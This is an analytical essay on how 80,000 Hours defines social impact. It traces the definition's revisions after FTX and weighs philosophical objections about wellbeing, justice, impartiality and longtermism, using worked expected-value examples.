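# How 80,000 Hours Defines Social Impact, and What the Definition Assumes

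## What the definition says and how its wording has changed

80,000 Hours is a London nonprofit that gives free advice to people who want to do good with their careers. Benjamin Todd and the philosopher William MacAskill founded it in Oxford in 2011 as a volunteer side project. It grew out of a talk they gave on career choice to just over twenty people, about six of whom later made big changes to their careers (Wiblin, Harris and Todd 2020, *Benjamin Todd on the key ideas of 80,000 Hours*). The founders first called the project High Impact Careers and then, briefly, 70,000 Hours. The present name refers to the length of a working life, based on 40 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, for 40 years (80,000 Hours, *Why read this guide?*). 80,000 Hours publishes articles, a career guide and podcasts, runs a job board and advises people one to one. It is part of effective altruism, the project and movement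 of using evidence and reasoning to find the best ways to help others and acting on them.

Anyone who ranks careers by the good they do needs some account of what "good" means. Todd's article 80,000 Hours' *What is social impact?* has a short version and a more careful one. In the short version, your social impact is "the number of people whose lives you improve and how much you improve them", counted "over the long term". ("People" is shorthand for any being whose experience matters morally.) In the careful version, which 80,000 Hours calls its working definition, social impact is

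> "(tentatively) about promoting total expected wellbeing — considered impartially, over the long term."

Nearly every word there has a job:

- *Promoting* means bringing about good things and preventing bad ones, which is more than keeping one's own hands clean.
- *Total* means added up over everyone who ever lives, so the number of lives counts as well as how good they are.
- *Expected* means weighted by probability, since nobody knows for certain what an action will lead to.
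- *Wellbeing* is whatever makes a life go better for the one who lives it, including happiness, health and the freedom to live as one wants.
- *Considered impartially* means that equal effects on wellbeing count equally, whoever feels them.
- *Over the long term* brings in indirect effects, including those on people not yet born.

80,000 Hours includes the word "tentatively" because it thinks there is a good chance that the definition is wrong, most obviously in treating wellbeing as the only thing worth promoting. It also calls the definition practical, because it wants to help people make better decisions and does not claim to have captured everything that matters morally. Since the definition is a rule of thumb for choosing jobs, a realistic case in which it leads people to choose the wrong job is a much stronger objection than an exotic thought experiment in which it gives the wrong answer.

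80,000 Hours adds several constraints to its working definition, which limit what a person may do even for the sake of a good outcome. It asks readers to try very hard not to do anything that seems very wrong to common sense, such as violating important legal or ethical rights. It also asks them to build an honest, humble and kind character, respect other people's values and be willing to compromise with them, and look after their own family, projects and wellbeing. Its slogan for all of this is "character, constraints and consequences", and social impact is only the "consequences" part.

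### The wording from 2017 to 2026

Todd (2017), in *80,000 Hours*, the book of the older career guide, defined social impact much more simply, by how many people's lives you make better and how big the improvement is. Much of the later definition already appeared in the remarks that followed. Todd told readers to handle uncertainty with probabilities, so that a 90% chance of helping 100 people is roughly as good as a certainty of helping 90, and to count effects "over the coming decades and beyond". None of the remarks concerned rights, character or competing values. Todd chose the 2017 wording because it was broad enough to include a lot and narrow enough that almost everyone would agree it mattered.

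By November 2019, 80,000 Hours had set limits on the pursuit of impact. It had given its "key ideas" page more prominence than the old guide, and in a conversation recorded that month with Wiblin and colleagues, Todd went through the page's moral positions: impartial concern for welfare, longtermism (roughly, giving priority to the long-run future), and "moral uncertainty and moderation". Moderation included not doing what is clearly wrong by common sense, even when the intellectual case for impact supports it, which Todd also called the "Don't do crazy things" principle. This principle predates the scandal that later made it prominent, and at this stage it was separate from the account of impact.

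Then it moved inside. 80,000 Hours' *Author archive* dates the first publication of *What is social impact?* to October 2021, and 80,000 Hours' *Starter guide* of April 2022 reprints the article. The working definition there is the same as today's except for its ending, "without sacrificing anything that might be of comparable moral importance". (When the 2022 text repeats the definition in its conclusion, the word "total" is missing. That is probably a slip, but "total" is the word that commits 80,000 Hours to counting extra lives as extra value.)

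The current article lacks that ending. 80,000 Hours may have removed it in March 2023, when the archive lists an update without details, or at another time after April 2022. *Can one person make a difference?*, a chapter of 80,000 Hours' May 2026 career guide, still includes the ending in a footnote that gives "our more precise definition". Somebody may have copied an outdated text, or 80,000 Hours may regard the two versions as interchangeable.

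The same 2026 chapter also changes the short version of the definition, which now multiplies three factors: how many people you help, how much you help them, and "how long the effects last". This makes duration harder to overlook but creates a risk of double counting. The article counts long-lasting effects because they reach more people, whereas the guide treats time as a separate factor. For example, if a well serves 100 villagers at a time for 60 years, one can multiply 100 people by 60 years, or count everyone who ever drinks from it and the years each of them does so. Someone who counts every generation of villagers and then multiplies by the full 60 years counts the same benefits more than once. The working definition avoids this problem because a total of everybody's wellbeing includes each benefit only once.

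### The revision after FTX

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, and US prosecutors charged its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried. 80,000 Hours had featured him as a good example of "earning to give", taking a well-paid job to donate. In May 2023 it published an account of the changes it had made to its site in response, listing *What is social impact?* among the articles that had changed most. 80,000 Hours had put more emphasis on character and on respecting a range of values, and had taken "easy opportunities to tone down language around maximisation and optimisation". The team thought it plausible that Bankman-Fried's readiness to embrace "naive maximising" had contributed to the decisions behind the collapse, but stood by the vast majority of its advice. The account does not mention the "comparable moral importance" clause.

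The 2022 and current texts differ most in how they treat consequences relative to rights and virtue. Both describe three answers that philosophers have given to the question of how to act ethically. Making the world better came first in 2022 and now comes last, after being virtuous and acting rightly. 80,000 Hours has also removed two passages from the 2022 text. In one, it reasoned that people can easily tell whether a career violates rights or involves virtuous behaviour, and that most careers look fine in those respects, "so there's less to gain from focusing there". In the other, it wrote that in real decisions the potential good consequences are "what we should focus on the most". It now warns instead that it is vital not to do what seems very wrong to common sense, even when doing it might lead to greater impact. It also now says that readers should strive to be "more impartial" rather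 than simply impartial.

The advice on restraint also became firmer. In 2022, 80,000 Hours advised readers to be "very cautious" about doing anything obviously wrong by common-sense standards. It now advises them to try very hard not to do such things at all, and it has added good character to its list of constraints.

The revision toned down the wording but left the underlying expected-value calculation unchanged. 80,000 Hours still holds that the potential consequences of our actions are usually the most ethically significant thing about them. It still treats the action with the greatest expected value as the theoretical ideal, and the last step of its recipe for a moral life is still to "do as much good as you can".

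### Singer's clause and what became of it

The missing clause almost certainly comes from Peter Singer's 1972 essay *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, which argues that if we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it. The wording is too similar to be a coincidence, although 80,000 Hours cites the essay only for its story of a child drowning in a pond, whom any passer-by should save even if it ruins their suit.

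Singer uses the phrase to mark where the duty to give stops. A new suit, a holiday or a bigger flat does not compare in importance with a child's life, so on his reasoning rich people should keep giving until another gift would harm them about as much as it would help others. 80,000 Hours uses the same words for nearly the opposite purpose. It makes no strong claims about obligation, and in 2022 it counted family, personal projects and one's own wellbeing among the things the clause was meant to protect, though few personal projects would pass Singer's test. 80,000 Hours also added the words "might be", so readers have to take a value into account even if they only suspect it is important.

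The 2022 definition included a clause, since removed, about not sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance. 80,000 Hours explained the clause as shorthand for several principles, including caution about obvious wrongs, and Singer, who also used the phrase, explicitly counted doing something wrong in itself as a sacrifice. But someone who had read only the definition would not have known this, and could have taken the clause as a comparison of sizes. Suppose a trader can steal $3 million from clients, undetected, and give it to a charity that distributes malaria nets. At Todd's estimate of about $3,000 per life saved, the theft would save about 1,000 lives, and the trader would seem to sacrifice nothing of comparable importance. Read this way, the clause is a poor safeguard, because the objection to the theft gets weaker as the trader steals more.

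The current text handles the trader's case more cleanly. The theft might well have a large social impact, as defined, but the trader should not commit it because it seems very wrong by common sense, regardless of the number of lives. Removing the clause also has a drawback. People quote definitions without the surrounding paragraphs, and the sentence by itself no longer contains any limit.

For ordinary career choices, only the presentation has changed. In 2022, 80,000 Hours treated most careers as acceptable on rights and virtue, then compared their impact. In the 2026 guide, it first eliminates careers that violate rights or compromise character, finds that the remaining ones still differ hugely in impact, and lets impact decide. A student choosing between medicine and the civil service would get the same shortlist from either version. The advice differs in substance only in the rare cases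 where someone believes the stakes are high enough to excuse a serious wrong, which are also the only cases where a constraint is needed.

### When a constraint costs impact

80,000 Hours also claims that paying attention to these other values is probably the best way to have the most impact anyway. In the 2022 article, it defended the clause mainly by appealing to moral uncertainty, and added that welfare rarely conflicts with values such as autonomy. It now gives the practical benefit as its first reason for the constraints, citing their indirect benefits and the limits of anyone's knowledge.

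Todd made the fuller argument in the 2019 conversation, telling host Robert Wiblin and colleagues that people who push one set of values at the expense of all others have a poor track record. Wiblin added that the rest of the world will try to stop people who refuse to compromise, and that a community coordinates badly when its members look for chances to betray one another. Overconfidence is also a problem, because a person who breaks a norm for the greater good relies on their own estimate of that good, and people tend to underestimate how much they don't know.

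This is convincing for fraud and lying, where discovery can wipe out the gains and damage everyone associated with the culprit. FTX is an example. It is weak evidence for a general rule, because the "track record" is a handful of remembered disasters and leaves out norm-breakers who succeeded quietly. It is weaker still for personal commitments. The *Starter guide* reasonably points out that people need work they can stick with for years, so looking after oneself serves impact too. But a parent who turns down a more effective job abroad because the children are settled at school may do less good. 80,000 Hours would not object to that choice, but it cannot defend it on grounds of impact.

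If constraints always increased impact, nobody would need to list them separately, because a well-informed search for impact would already lead to them. They matter when following them reduces impact. 80,000 Hours does not endorse acts that seem very wrong, whatever their impact. This rule is fairly clear, but common sense is an odd basis for it. In the same article, 80,000 Hours defends humility by noting that many past moral views now look abhorrent, and those views were common sense at the time. In the 1850s, an American who hid a fugitive slave broke the law and did something that many respectable neighbours thought very wrong. Rights would be a more reliable guide in that case, since the fugitive's right to freedom outweighs any claim of the owner's. But 80,000 Hours gives rights violations as an example of what common sense forbids, and does not say which should take priority when rights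 and common sense conflict.

80,000 Hours gives less guidance on conduct that doesn't cross the bright line. It notes that many people think the constraints are valuable in themselves, and since it is unsure who is right, it tries to consider several moral perspectives and do "what makes sense on balance". It doesn't say how much weight to give each perspective, so readers have to decide for themselves whether, for example, to shade the truth in a fundraising letter or break a promise to a colleague for the sake of a more important project. In an optional exercise in the 2026 guide, 80,000 Hours asks readers whether their careers involve any conflicts between impact, character and the rights of others, but it doesn't tell them what to do if they find one.

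## Whose wellbeing counts, and whether anything else does

On the working definition, impact consists of wellbeing, and philosophers disagree about what wellbeing is. 80,000 Hours lists three main views. On the hedonic view, your life goes well to the extent that it contains good mental states rather than bad ones. 80,000 Hours includes meaning, discovery and connection among the good ones, so its version is broader than the usual balance of pleasure over pain. On the preference satisfaction view, your life goes well if you actually get what you want, and feeling satisfied isn't enough. On objective list theories, goods such as friendship, knowledge and health make your life better whether or not you want or enjoy them.

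In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick devised a thought experiment, the experience machine, about which these views disagree. The machine can give you any experiences you like for the rest of your life, such as that of writing a great novel, and once you are plugged in you won't know that they are unreal. A hedonist has to accept that plugging in would be good for you if the experiences were pleasant enough. On a desire theory it would be bad for anyone who wants to actually write a novel, not just experience writing one. But someone who only ever wanted pleasant experiences would get everything they wanted from the machine. An objective list theorist can still count that person's lack of real friends and real knowledge as a loss.

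Most people say they would refuse to plug into the experience machine. The Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2020) suggests imagining that you are the last person alive, to rule out duties to others as the reason. The refusal may still be weak evidence against hedonism. Weijers, in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, argues that the best explanation for it is status quo bias, an irrational preference for things to stay as they are. Bramble (2016), in *The Experience Machine*, doubts that desire theories escape the problem as neatly as most philosophers assume. Desire theories also face another problem, which Derek Parfit illustrated with a drug that gives no pleasure but causes suffering if you stop taking it. An addict with a free supply satisfies a strong desire every morning, yet the addiction hardly seems to improve their life.

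### Does the choice of theory matter?

80,000 Hours doesn't pick a theory of wellbeing, because it rarely finds that the choice affects decisions such as which global problems to work on. This is plausible for most human problems. Curing a painful disease reduces suffering, satisfies a desire to be well and restores health, so all three theories count it as a benefit.

The Happier Lives Institute, which researches how to increase wellbeing most effectively, agrees that the theories often converge, but thinks the evidence on where they differ is far from complete. For example, a high income does more for life satisfaction, which is how people judge their lives overall, than for how happy they feel from moment to moment. Hedonists care about momentary happiness, while life satisfaction fits a "global" desire theory, on which only desires about your life as a whole count. A donor comparing cash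 grants with treatment for depression could therefore reach different conclusions depending on which theory they use. But this would affect the choice of programme more than the choice of problem, so it does little to weaken 80,000 Hours' claim.

Animals are a harder case. Todd said on the economics podcast EconTalk (2026) that there are about a trillion factory-farmed animals. A hedonist would say that a hen is badly off if she is in pain. On a global desire theory, a hen presumably has no wellbeing, because she has no desires about how her life goes overall. Few people would accept this conclusion, which could be avoided by using different theories for humans and animals. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*, the most common view is that a single theory applies to every being whose life can go well or badly.

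80,000 Hours thinks people who disagree about priorities usually disagree about where to draw the boundary of moral concern, rather than about what wellbeing is. But the two questions aren't independent. If a theory of wellbeing implies that hens have none, then on that theory nobody can promote hens' wellbeing.

For digital minds, hedonism is the more restrictive theory. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that on desire and objective list theories, some AI systems have wellbeing even if they feel nothing. Their candidates are language agents, programs that add things like memory and planning to a large language model. If an agent can have desires, and satisfying desires makes a life go better, it isn't obvious why consciousness should be needed too. They imagine a being that behaves exactly like a human but has no experiences. It would be odd if giving it a single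 unchanging experience, a plain white visual field, made satisfying its desires good for it. They think that adding a constant mild pleasure wouldn't make the difference either.

Veit, in *Is consciousness required for AI welfare?*, replies that these are the wrong experiences because they are unconnected to what the being wants. This objection wouldn't apply to an AI that felt satisfaction when it achieved its goals. Veit also points out that health plausibly belongs on an objective list, but nobody concludes that a healthy plant has welfare. *Are current AI systems capable of well-being?*, another reply, argues that the leading versions of all three theories don't imply that current AI systems have wellbeing.

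80,000 Hours takes a side in this dispute, perhaps without meaning to. It uses "people" to mean beings whose experience matters, which includes conscious machines but excludes an agent that has desires and no experiences. That is defensible, but the choice of theory matters because 80,000 Hours expects that digital beings could exist in very large numbers. On a simple desire theory, a company could create huge amounts of wellbeing by building agents whose desires are very easy to satisfy. On a hedonist theory, this would create no wellbeing unless the agents could feel.

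### Adding wellbeing up

Welfarism is the view that how good an outcome is depends only on the wellbeing in it. 80,000 Hours adopts it as a tentative hypothesis, and *The Definition of Effective Altruism* (MacAskill, 2019) explains why the movement as a whole does the same. MacAskill argues that white supremacists could count as effective altruists if the definition allowed any view of the good, but that requiring one precise theory would misrepresent a movement whose members disagree about what is good. His compromise is "tentative impartial welfarism", which excludes views on which art or biodiversity has value in itself, and views on which compatriots count for more than foreigners.

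MacAskill treats the focus on wellbeing as a tentative working assumption. He thinks that, in the world as it is now, the best ways to promote wellbeing are broadly the best ways to do good, and he would change the definition if effective altruists stopped believing this. In a 2015 survey of the movement's leaders, 52.5% wanted welfarism and impartiality in the definition and 25% did not.

MacAskill's formal condition is quite weak. Under it, two worlds containing the same people are equally good if each person in one can be paired with somebody in the other who has the same wellbeing. Pummer and MacAskill (2019), in *Effective Altruism*, give an example in which Anya has 1 unit of wellbeing, Basilio 10 and Chloe 100. If the three swap wellbeing levels, the outcome is no better or worse. If each of them had 37 units instead, no such pairing would be possible, so the condition doesn't determine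 which outcome is better.

80,000 Hours' word "total" does. Since 1 + 10 + 100 = 111 and 3 × 37 = 111, the outcomes are equally good, and one more unit for Chloe would make the unequal one better. Prioritarians disagree, because they hold that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. One simple way to model this (there are many others) is to take the square root of each person's wellbeing before adding:

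| Anya, Basilio, Chloe | Total | Sum of square roots |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 10, 100 | 111 | 14.2 |
| 37, 37, 37 | 111 | 18.2 |
| 23, 23, 23 | 69 | 14.4 |

This prioritarian prefers 37 each to the unequal outcome, and would even accept 23 each, although total wellbeing would then be 42 units lower. The formula is still welfarist and impartial, because it depends only on wellbeing and treats everyone alike. It therefore fits MacAskill's definition, though not a literal reading of 80,000 Hours'. In practice the gap is smaller than the table suggests, because the units measure wellbeing rather than money. An extra pound usually does more for a poor person than a rich one, so maximising the total already favours the poor to some extent.

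A simple total also lets many tiny benefits outweigh a few huge ones. In an example from Pummer and MacAskill, preventing a mild headache is worth 0.01 units and preventing a death is worth 1,000. Sparing 200,001 people a headache then does more good than saving two lives. They call this way of adding highly controversial, and think effective altruism needs only a more limited version, in which the number of people who benefit and the size of their benefits both matter.

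### Justice, rights and nature

Gabriel, in *Effective Altruism and Its Critics*, offers three cases in which maximising total wellbeing seems unjust:

- *Two villages.* A donor can split money equally between two villages that know nothing of each other, or give it all to one of them and do marginally more good.
- *Ultra-poverty.* One programme lifts literate men in cities out of poverty. Another helps illiterate widows and disabled people in rural areas, who are worse off, but it raises overall welfare less.
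- *Sweatshop.* Dangerous factories are lifting many people out of poverty and killing some of their workers. A donor could fund a campaign for safety laws, which would also reduce the number of jobs.

A welfarist can agree with Gabriel about the villages and the widows by caring about how wellbeing is distributed instead of simply adding it up. The sweatshop case is a greater threat to welfarism itself, because Gabriel thinks workers have a right to protection that other people's gains can't outweigh. Autonomy can pose the same threat. If a competent patient refuses an operation, many people would think it wrong to operate even if she would be better off afterwards. Nature and art raise a different problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it plausible that a world containing nothing but a Vermeer painting has value, even though nobody is there to benefit from it.

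Some well-known criticisms of effective altruism are not aimed at welfarism. In *Stop the Robot Apocalypse*, Srinivasan complains mainly that the movement ignores the political causes of misery, such as debt, imperialism and exploitation. She grants that effective altruism could in principle "plug values like justice, dignity or self-determination into its algorithms". On EconTalk, Russ Roberts objected that utilitarian approaches favour what can be measured, and so might undervalue the pleasure people get from cheap books. But that pleasure is part of wellbeing, so his objection is about measurement rather than welfarism.

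Alice Crary's objection in *Against 'Effective Altruism'* is more fundamental, and she wouldn't accept Srinivasan's suggestion of adding justice to the calculation. Following the philosopher Philippa Foot, Crary treats benevolence, or concern for others' wellbeing, as one part of morality, and justice, in the sense of giving people what they are owed, as another. The two sometimes conflict, and when justice rightly prevails, Crary denies that the loss of wellbeing makes the result morally worse. On her view there is no neutral standpoint from which to rank outcomes by how much good they contain, so talk of doing the "most good" is confused. She does allow talk of good states of affairs within the pursuit of others' wellbeing. 80,000 Hours might therefore keep its definition as a measure of benevolence, provided it stopped treating the result as a measure of how good the world is.

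80,000 Hours responds to such doubts partly by saying that its definition is tentative, but this doesn't help the donor in the ultra-poverty case. Someone who thinks there is a 30% chance that prioritarians are right should presumably give the widows some extra weight, and 80,000 Hours doesn't say how much. Gabriel makes more practical suggestions, such as using equality and priority to break ties, checking whether recommended programmes seriously harm anyone, and tailoring advice to people's values.

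80,000 Hours also argues that other values often coincide with wellbeing. A healthy environment supports more and better lives, and people with very different values can agree on preventing human extinction. These values often do coincide, but MacAskill himself thinks effective altruists are unlikely to work on correcting an injustice when they believe something else would do more good overall. Donors have also faced Gabriel's dilemma about the very poorest when deciding whom to target with microfinance, according to studies he cites.

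Chappell (2023), in *Why Not Effective Altruism?*, answers the charge that maximising abandons the people who are hardest to help. If Oxfam pays for 100 children in South Sudan to go to school when it could have paid for 1,000 in Bangladesh, it leaves 900 more children without help. This is a good reply if the children are equally badly off, but it doesn't answer Gabriel's example, in which the widows are in greater need than the men.

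The remaining reply is that impact isn't all that matters. This works well for values that limit a person's own conduct, such as honesty, but badly for equality. A donor choosing between the two villages wrongs nobody either way, so those limits don't apply and the choice depends only on total wellbeing. Similarly, a donor who declines to fund the safety campaign doesn't injure any workers; the factory owners do. If equality should affect these choices, it must either be part of what makes an outcome good or be a separate aim that competes with impact. *Effective Justice* (Crisp and Pummer, 2020) explores a project with a separate aim of this kind, a counterpart of effective altruism devoted to justice.

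### Impartiality and personal ties

On an impartial view, where people live doesn't matter, so it is better to send a donation abroad if it would help more people there than at home. 80,000 Hours also sees little reason to discount people's interests just because they will live in the future. It recommends giving many animals' interests "significant weight" but is unsure exactly how much, and it doesn't say whether equal suffering counts equally across species. It may think a pig's suffering counts as much as equal human suffering, and be unsure how much pigs suffer. Or it may think a pig's suffering counts for less even when it is just as bad, which would depart from impartiality.

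On the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, a reader called SanteriK objected that a short definition of impact on another of 80,000 Hours' pages, "what helps the most people live better lives in the long term", didn't mention animals. Another reader pointed to a footnote in the full article that includes them, but SanteriK still found "people" misleading, and suspected that the word might also be there to avoid putting off readers who don't care about animals. Cody, replying for 80,000 Hours, said that the body of the article also discusses animals several times and that there can be a trade-off between brevity and complete precision, and promised to review the wording. SanteriK accepted that the trade-off is difficult. 80,000 Hours does count animals, as Cody said, but a reader who stopped at the summary would leave out a trillion or so farmed animals, which could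 change which problem they chose to work on.

A different objection is that impartiality leaves no proper place for personal ties. In the 1970s and 1980s the philosopher Bernard Williams argued that viewing our lives from a detached standpoint forces us to set aside the relationships and projects we value most, and so threatens our integrity. Srinivasan makes a similar point with a choice between consoling a bereaved friend for a few hours and using the time to earn money for an effective charity. She argues that you should stay because the person in distress is your friend, and that even a rule letting you stay because you have done enough good elsewhere gives the wrong reason.

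80,000 Hours replies that its standard applies only "insofar as your goal is to 'make a difference'". It doesn't ask people to treat everyone equally in all circumstances, and it accepts care for friends and family as a goal in its own right. So you can console your friend for the reason Srinivasan gives. Chappell similarly suggests that people could meet their special obligations first, then pursue effective altruism.

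This deals with the friend, but not with attachments people form while doing good. MacAskill once visited a hospital in Ethiopia for women with fistula, a debilitating condition, and hugged some of the patients. He later decided against donating to the hospital's main charitable backer because he thought he could help people more elsewhere and that it was arbitrary that he had seen this problem up close. Srinivasan thinks a hug and a word of thanks might change what a person has reason to do. By 80,000 Hours' standard they don't, except perhaps by motivating the person to help.

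The aims of a career are also hard to separate. A teacher who has spent 20 years at a school in her home town is doing good, pursuing a personal project and looking after people she knows, all in the same job. By 80,000 Hours' standard, she may have reason to leave if she counts teaching as her attempt to have an impact, but the standard doesn't apply if she counts it as a personal project. She has to decide which it is, and Williams's point was that a detached standpoint is a bad one for making that decision.

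### "Is this just utilitarianism?"

80,000 Hours describes utilitarianism as the claim that you are morally obliged to do whatever most increases wellbeing, as the hedonic view understands it. It says its own position is different because it makes no strong claims about obligation, leaves room for other values and other accounts of wellbeing, doesn't endorse harming people for the greater good, and is very uncertain about which moral theory is correct.

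The reference to hedonism is a mistake, or at least too narrow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines utilitarianism as the view that morality requires only maximising total wellbeing, and treats the nature of wellbeing as a separate question. Jeremy Bentham, one of the founders of utilitarianism, was a hedonist, but a utilitarian can also hold a desire theory or an objective list theory. Being open to all three therefore doesn't distinguish 80,000 Hours from utilitarians in general. Being uncertain does little to distinguish it either, since utilitarians can be uncertain too.

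80,000 Hours does differ from utilitarianism on obligation and harm. A utilitarian thinks you must keep making sacrifices as long as others gain more than you lose, while 80,000 Hours says only that helping more people is better than helping fewer. MacAskill draws the same two distinctions for effective altruism, and adds that effective altruists needn't believe that the good equals the sum of wellbeing. 80,000 Hours can't fully rely on this last point, because it defines impact as a sum of wellbeing, even though it holds that definition tentatively. If two jobs involve no wrongdoing, a utilitarian and a careers adviser applying the working definition would rank them in the same order, though the utilitarian would add that you have a duty to take the better one.

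## Expected value and the long-term future

An adviser ranking two jobs by the working definition has to compare totals that include everyone who will ever live, without knowing how either job will turn out. Expected value is the standard tool for this. You multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results.

An action's impact is the difference it makes, so you do the same sum for the counterfactual, meaning what would happen otherwise, and subtract it (Σ means "add up over all the outcomes"):

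> expected impact = Σ (probability if you act × value) − Σ (probability otherwise × value)

Suppose you would save 60 lives in a job, and the next-best applicant would have saved 50. Your impact is 10 lives.

"Value" here means total wellbeing, and "over the long term" has no end date. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, the philosopher Toby Ord draws humanity's value at each moment as a curve. The future's value is the area under the curve, and an action's value is the area between that curve and the one the action would produce. If the area under the curve might be enormous, a tiny change in the probability of losing it can outweigh a large and certain benefit today.

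80,000 Hours treats expected value as an ideal but warns against using it as a routine method. Explicit estimates often omit things and are too optimistic, so rules of thumb or intuition may find the best action more reliably. According to 80,000 Hours' *Expected value*, little of the organisation's own work involves such estimates. The organisation also rejects the ideal in some extreme cases. It would refuse a bet with a 51% chance of doubling the value of the world's future and a 49% chance of destroying the world, even though the expected value is arguably positive. It admits it has no theory of where such exceptions begin.

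### The argument for longtermism

80,000 Hours was interested in the far future long before it wrote the working definition. Its *How important are future generations?* (2013) reported Nick Beckstead's conclusion that effects on civilisation's long-term direction probably matter most in judging a cause. 80,000 Hours' current argument, in *Longtermism*, has three premises.

*Future lives matter.* Derek Parfit imagined leaving broken glass in a wood, where it wounds a child a hundred years later. It hardly seems to matter that the child wasn't born when you dropped the glass. Some economists would discount future lives by a fixed percentage a year, as they do with money. But you can invest money to earn a return, which you can't do with wellbeing. Also, at 3% a year, one person's suffering today would count as much as that of 16 trillion people in 1,000 years. *The case for strong longtermism*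 (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) calls a zero discount rate on wellbeing nearly essential to its argument. Most moral philosophers accept a zero rate, but Greaves and MacAskill cite a survey in which only 38% of economists who specialise in discounting did.

*The future may contain very many people.* If 8 billion people live in each century for the next 500 million years, the total is forty quadrillion. Space settlement or digital minds could make it far larger. As *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) points out, the future's vast scale comes mostly from the number of individuals, which is why the word "total" in the definition matters so much.

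*We can affect how their lives go.* 80,000 Hours is most confident about preventing extinction, and less confident about "trajectory changes" such as preventing a permanent totalitarian regime. It takes seriously the journalist Kelsey Piper's doubt that anyone can reliably bring about such changes. The premise also depends on there being a risk to reduce. Many longtermists consider AI the leading existential risk this century. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) observes that doubts about the arguments for AI risk may therefore weaken the case for longtermism too.

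### Two programmes

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a donor can fund one of two programmes. Programme A saves 1,000 lives for certain. Programme B cuts the chance of human extinction this century by one in 100 million.

| Which lives count | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| The 8 billion people alive now | 1,000 | 80 |
| Those, plus a trillion future people | 1,000 | 10,080 |
| Those alive now, plus 10 billion in each later century that humanity survives, with a one-in-six extinction risk per century | 1,000 | 580 |

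In the last row, humanity has a 5/6 chance of surviving the first later century, a 25/36 chance of surviving the first two, and so on. If r is the risk per century, these chances add up to (1 − r)/r, which is 5. Five centuries contain 50 billion lives, and one 100-millionth of that is 500. Adding the 80 expected lives saved among people alive now gives 580.

B beats A only if the later risk per century is below a threshold slightly under 10%. B is worth 9,980 lives if the risk is 1%, but only 980 if it is 10%, slightly less than A. 80,000 Hours says that an irreducible 10% risk every century would "dramatically reduce the pull of longtermism".

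### Is it bad if happy people never exist?

On a person-affecting view, ethics is about improving people's lives, and creating additional happy people has no value in itself. Extinction would be terrible for the 8 billion people it killed, but the trillion who were never born would lose nothing. So only the first row of the table counts, and A is clearly the better option.

80,000 Hours replies by describing a choice between creating someone with an amazing life and creating someone else whose life is barely worth living. It argues that if creating happy people is neutral, you have no reason to prefer the first, which seems bizarre. It adds that climate policy changes who is born, so a strict person-affecting view would have given past governments little reason to protect people not yet born.

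These are good objections to the strictest views, but they don't restore the case for Programme B. Someone who holds a "wide" person-affecting view, which Greaves and MacAskill describe, compares the people in two populations pair by pair, even when they are different individuals. That person can prefer the amazing life to the poor one and still deny that an empty future is worse than a full one.

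The total view has its own awkward implication, which Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. Ten billion people with 100 units of wellbeing each have a trillion units in total. Two trillion people with 1 unit each, whose lives are barely worth living, have two trillion. On the total view, the second population is better, and any flourishing population is worse than some larger one whose members' lives are barely worth living. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that both sides of the debate face counterintuitive results.

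The best reply on behalf of longtermism is to focus on trajectory changes, which would make future people's lives better. Greaves and MacAskill point out that if a dictator or a badly designed superintelligent AI took permanent control, there might still be a huge population, living worse lives than it could have had. Most views of population ethics, including wide person-affecting ones, count preventing that as good. So a donor who rejects the total view can still be a longtermist, but has to rely on trajectory changes, which 80,000 Hours is less sure anyone can bring about.

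80,000 Hours calls the total view the most plausible, but says it isn't certain and puts some weight on other views. It gives no percentage for its confidence in the total view. It is "inclined to reject" person-affecting views, though it also says that because of moral uncertainty it cares more about the present generation than a naive count would suggest.

In this example, the missing percentage (the donor's exact confidence in the total view) matters less than the length of the future. Suppose the donor averages the two views, weighted by how much they believe each. This method is disputed, and 80,000 Hours does not say that it uses it. With a trillion future lives at stake, B beats A once the total view gets more than 9.2% of the weight. With a permanent one-in-six risk, B loses even if the total view gets 100%.

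### Will the danger pass?

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that a high existential risk, if it persists, makes reducing it less valuable, whereas people who worry about existential risk often say that a high risk makes reducing it astronomically valuable. In his simplest model, every century has the same value and carries the same risk. Eliminating all of this century's risk is worth no more than one extra century of human life, because extinction is still likely to come soon after. Thorstad grants the total view and expected value for the sake of argument, so longtermists can't answer him by defending those assumptions.

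This is awkward for 80,000 Hours, which cites Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe in the next century to show that longtermism doesn't rest on negligible risks. If that risk continues, the last row of the table applies. Longtermists who believe the estimate therefore have to assume that the risk is high now but will fall later, a situation the astronomer Carl Sagan called a "time of perils". In the example, if the risk stays at one in six for two more centuries and then drops to one in 1,000, B is worth about 69,600 lives. If the drop comes only after fifty centuries, B is worth about 590 lives. The break-even point is about thirty centuries.

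Thorstad doubts that a quick and lasting drop in risk is likely. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser, but say little about how. Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that richer societies will spend more on safety. In his model, though, risk comes from consumption, whereas the risks that worry people most come from new technology, which may keep getting more dangerous. Thorstad sets aside the possibility that AI will end the time of perils, for example by putting civilisation under one body capable of managing the risks. This is a big gap, since many longtermists expect AI to determine how the future goes.

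*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of Thorstad, offers a reply that doesn't require predicting a time of perils. It quotes Beckstead, who thinks it would be overconfident to be nearly sure either that humans will survive for a billion years or that they won't. Suppose the donor in the example is 99% sure that the risk will stay at one in six forever, and sees a 1% chance that it will be one in 1,000 in every later century. B is then worth about 1,570 lives, which makes it the better option. So Thorstad needs either near-certainty that nothing like a time of perils will happen, or a reason not to let an unlikely optimistic scenario dominate the sum.

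Thorstad (2023) argues in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that correcting common errors, such as ignoring the background risk from other sources, lowers the value of risk reduction to well below leading estimates. Bentham's Bulldog (2025) rejects that conclusion in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*.

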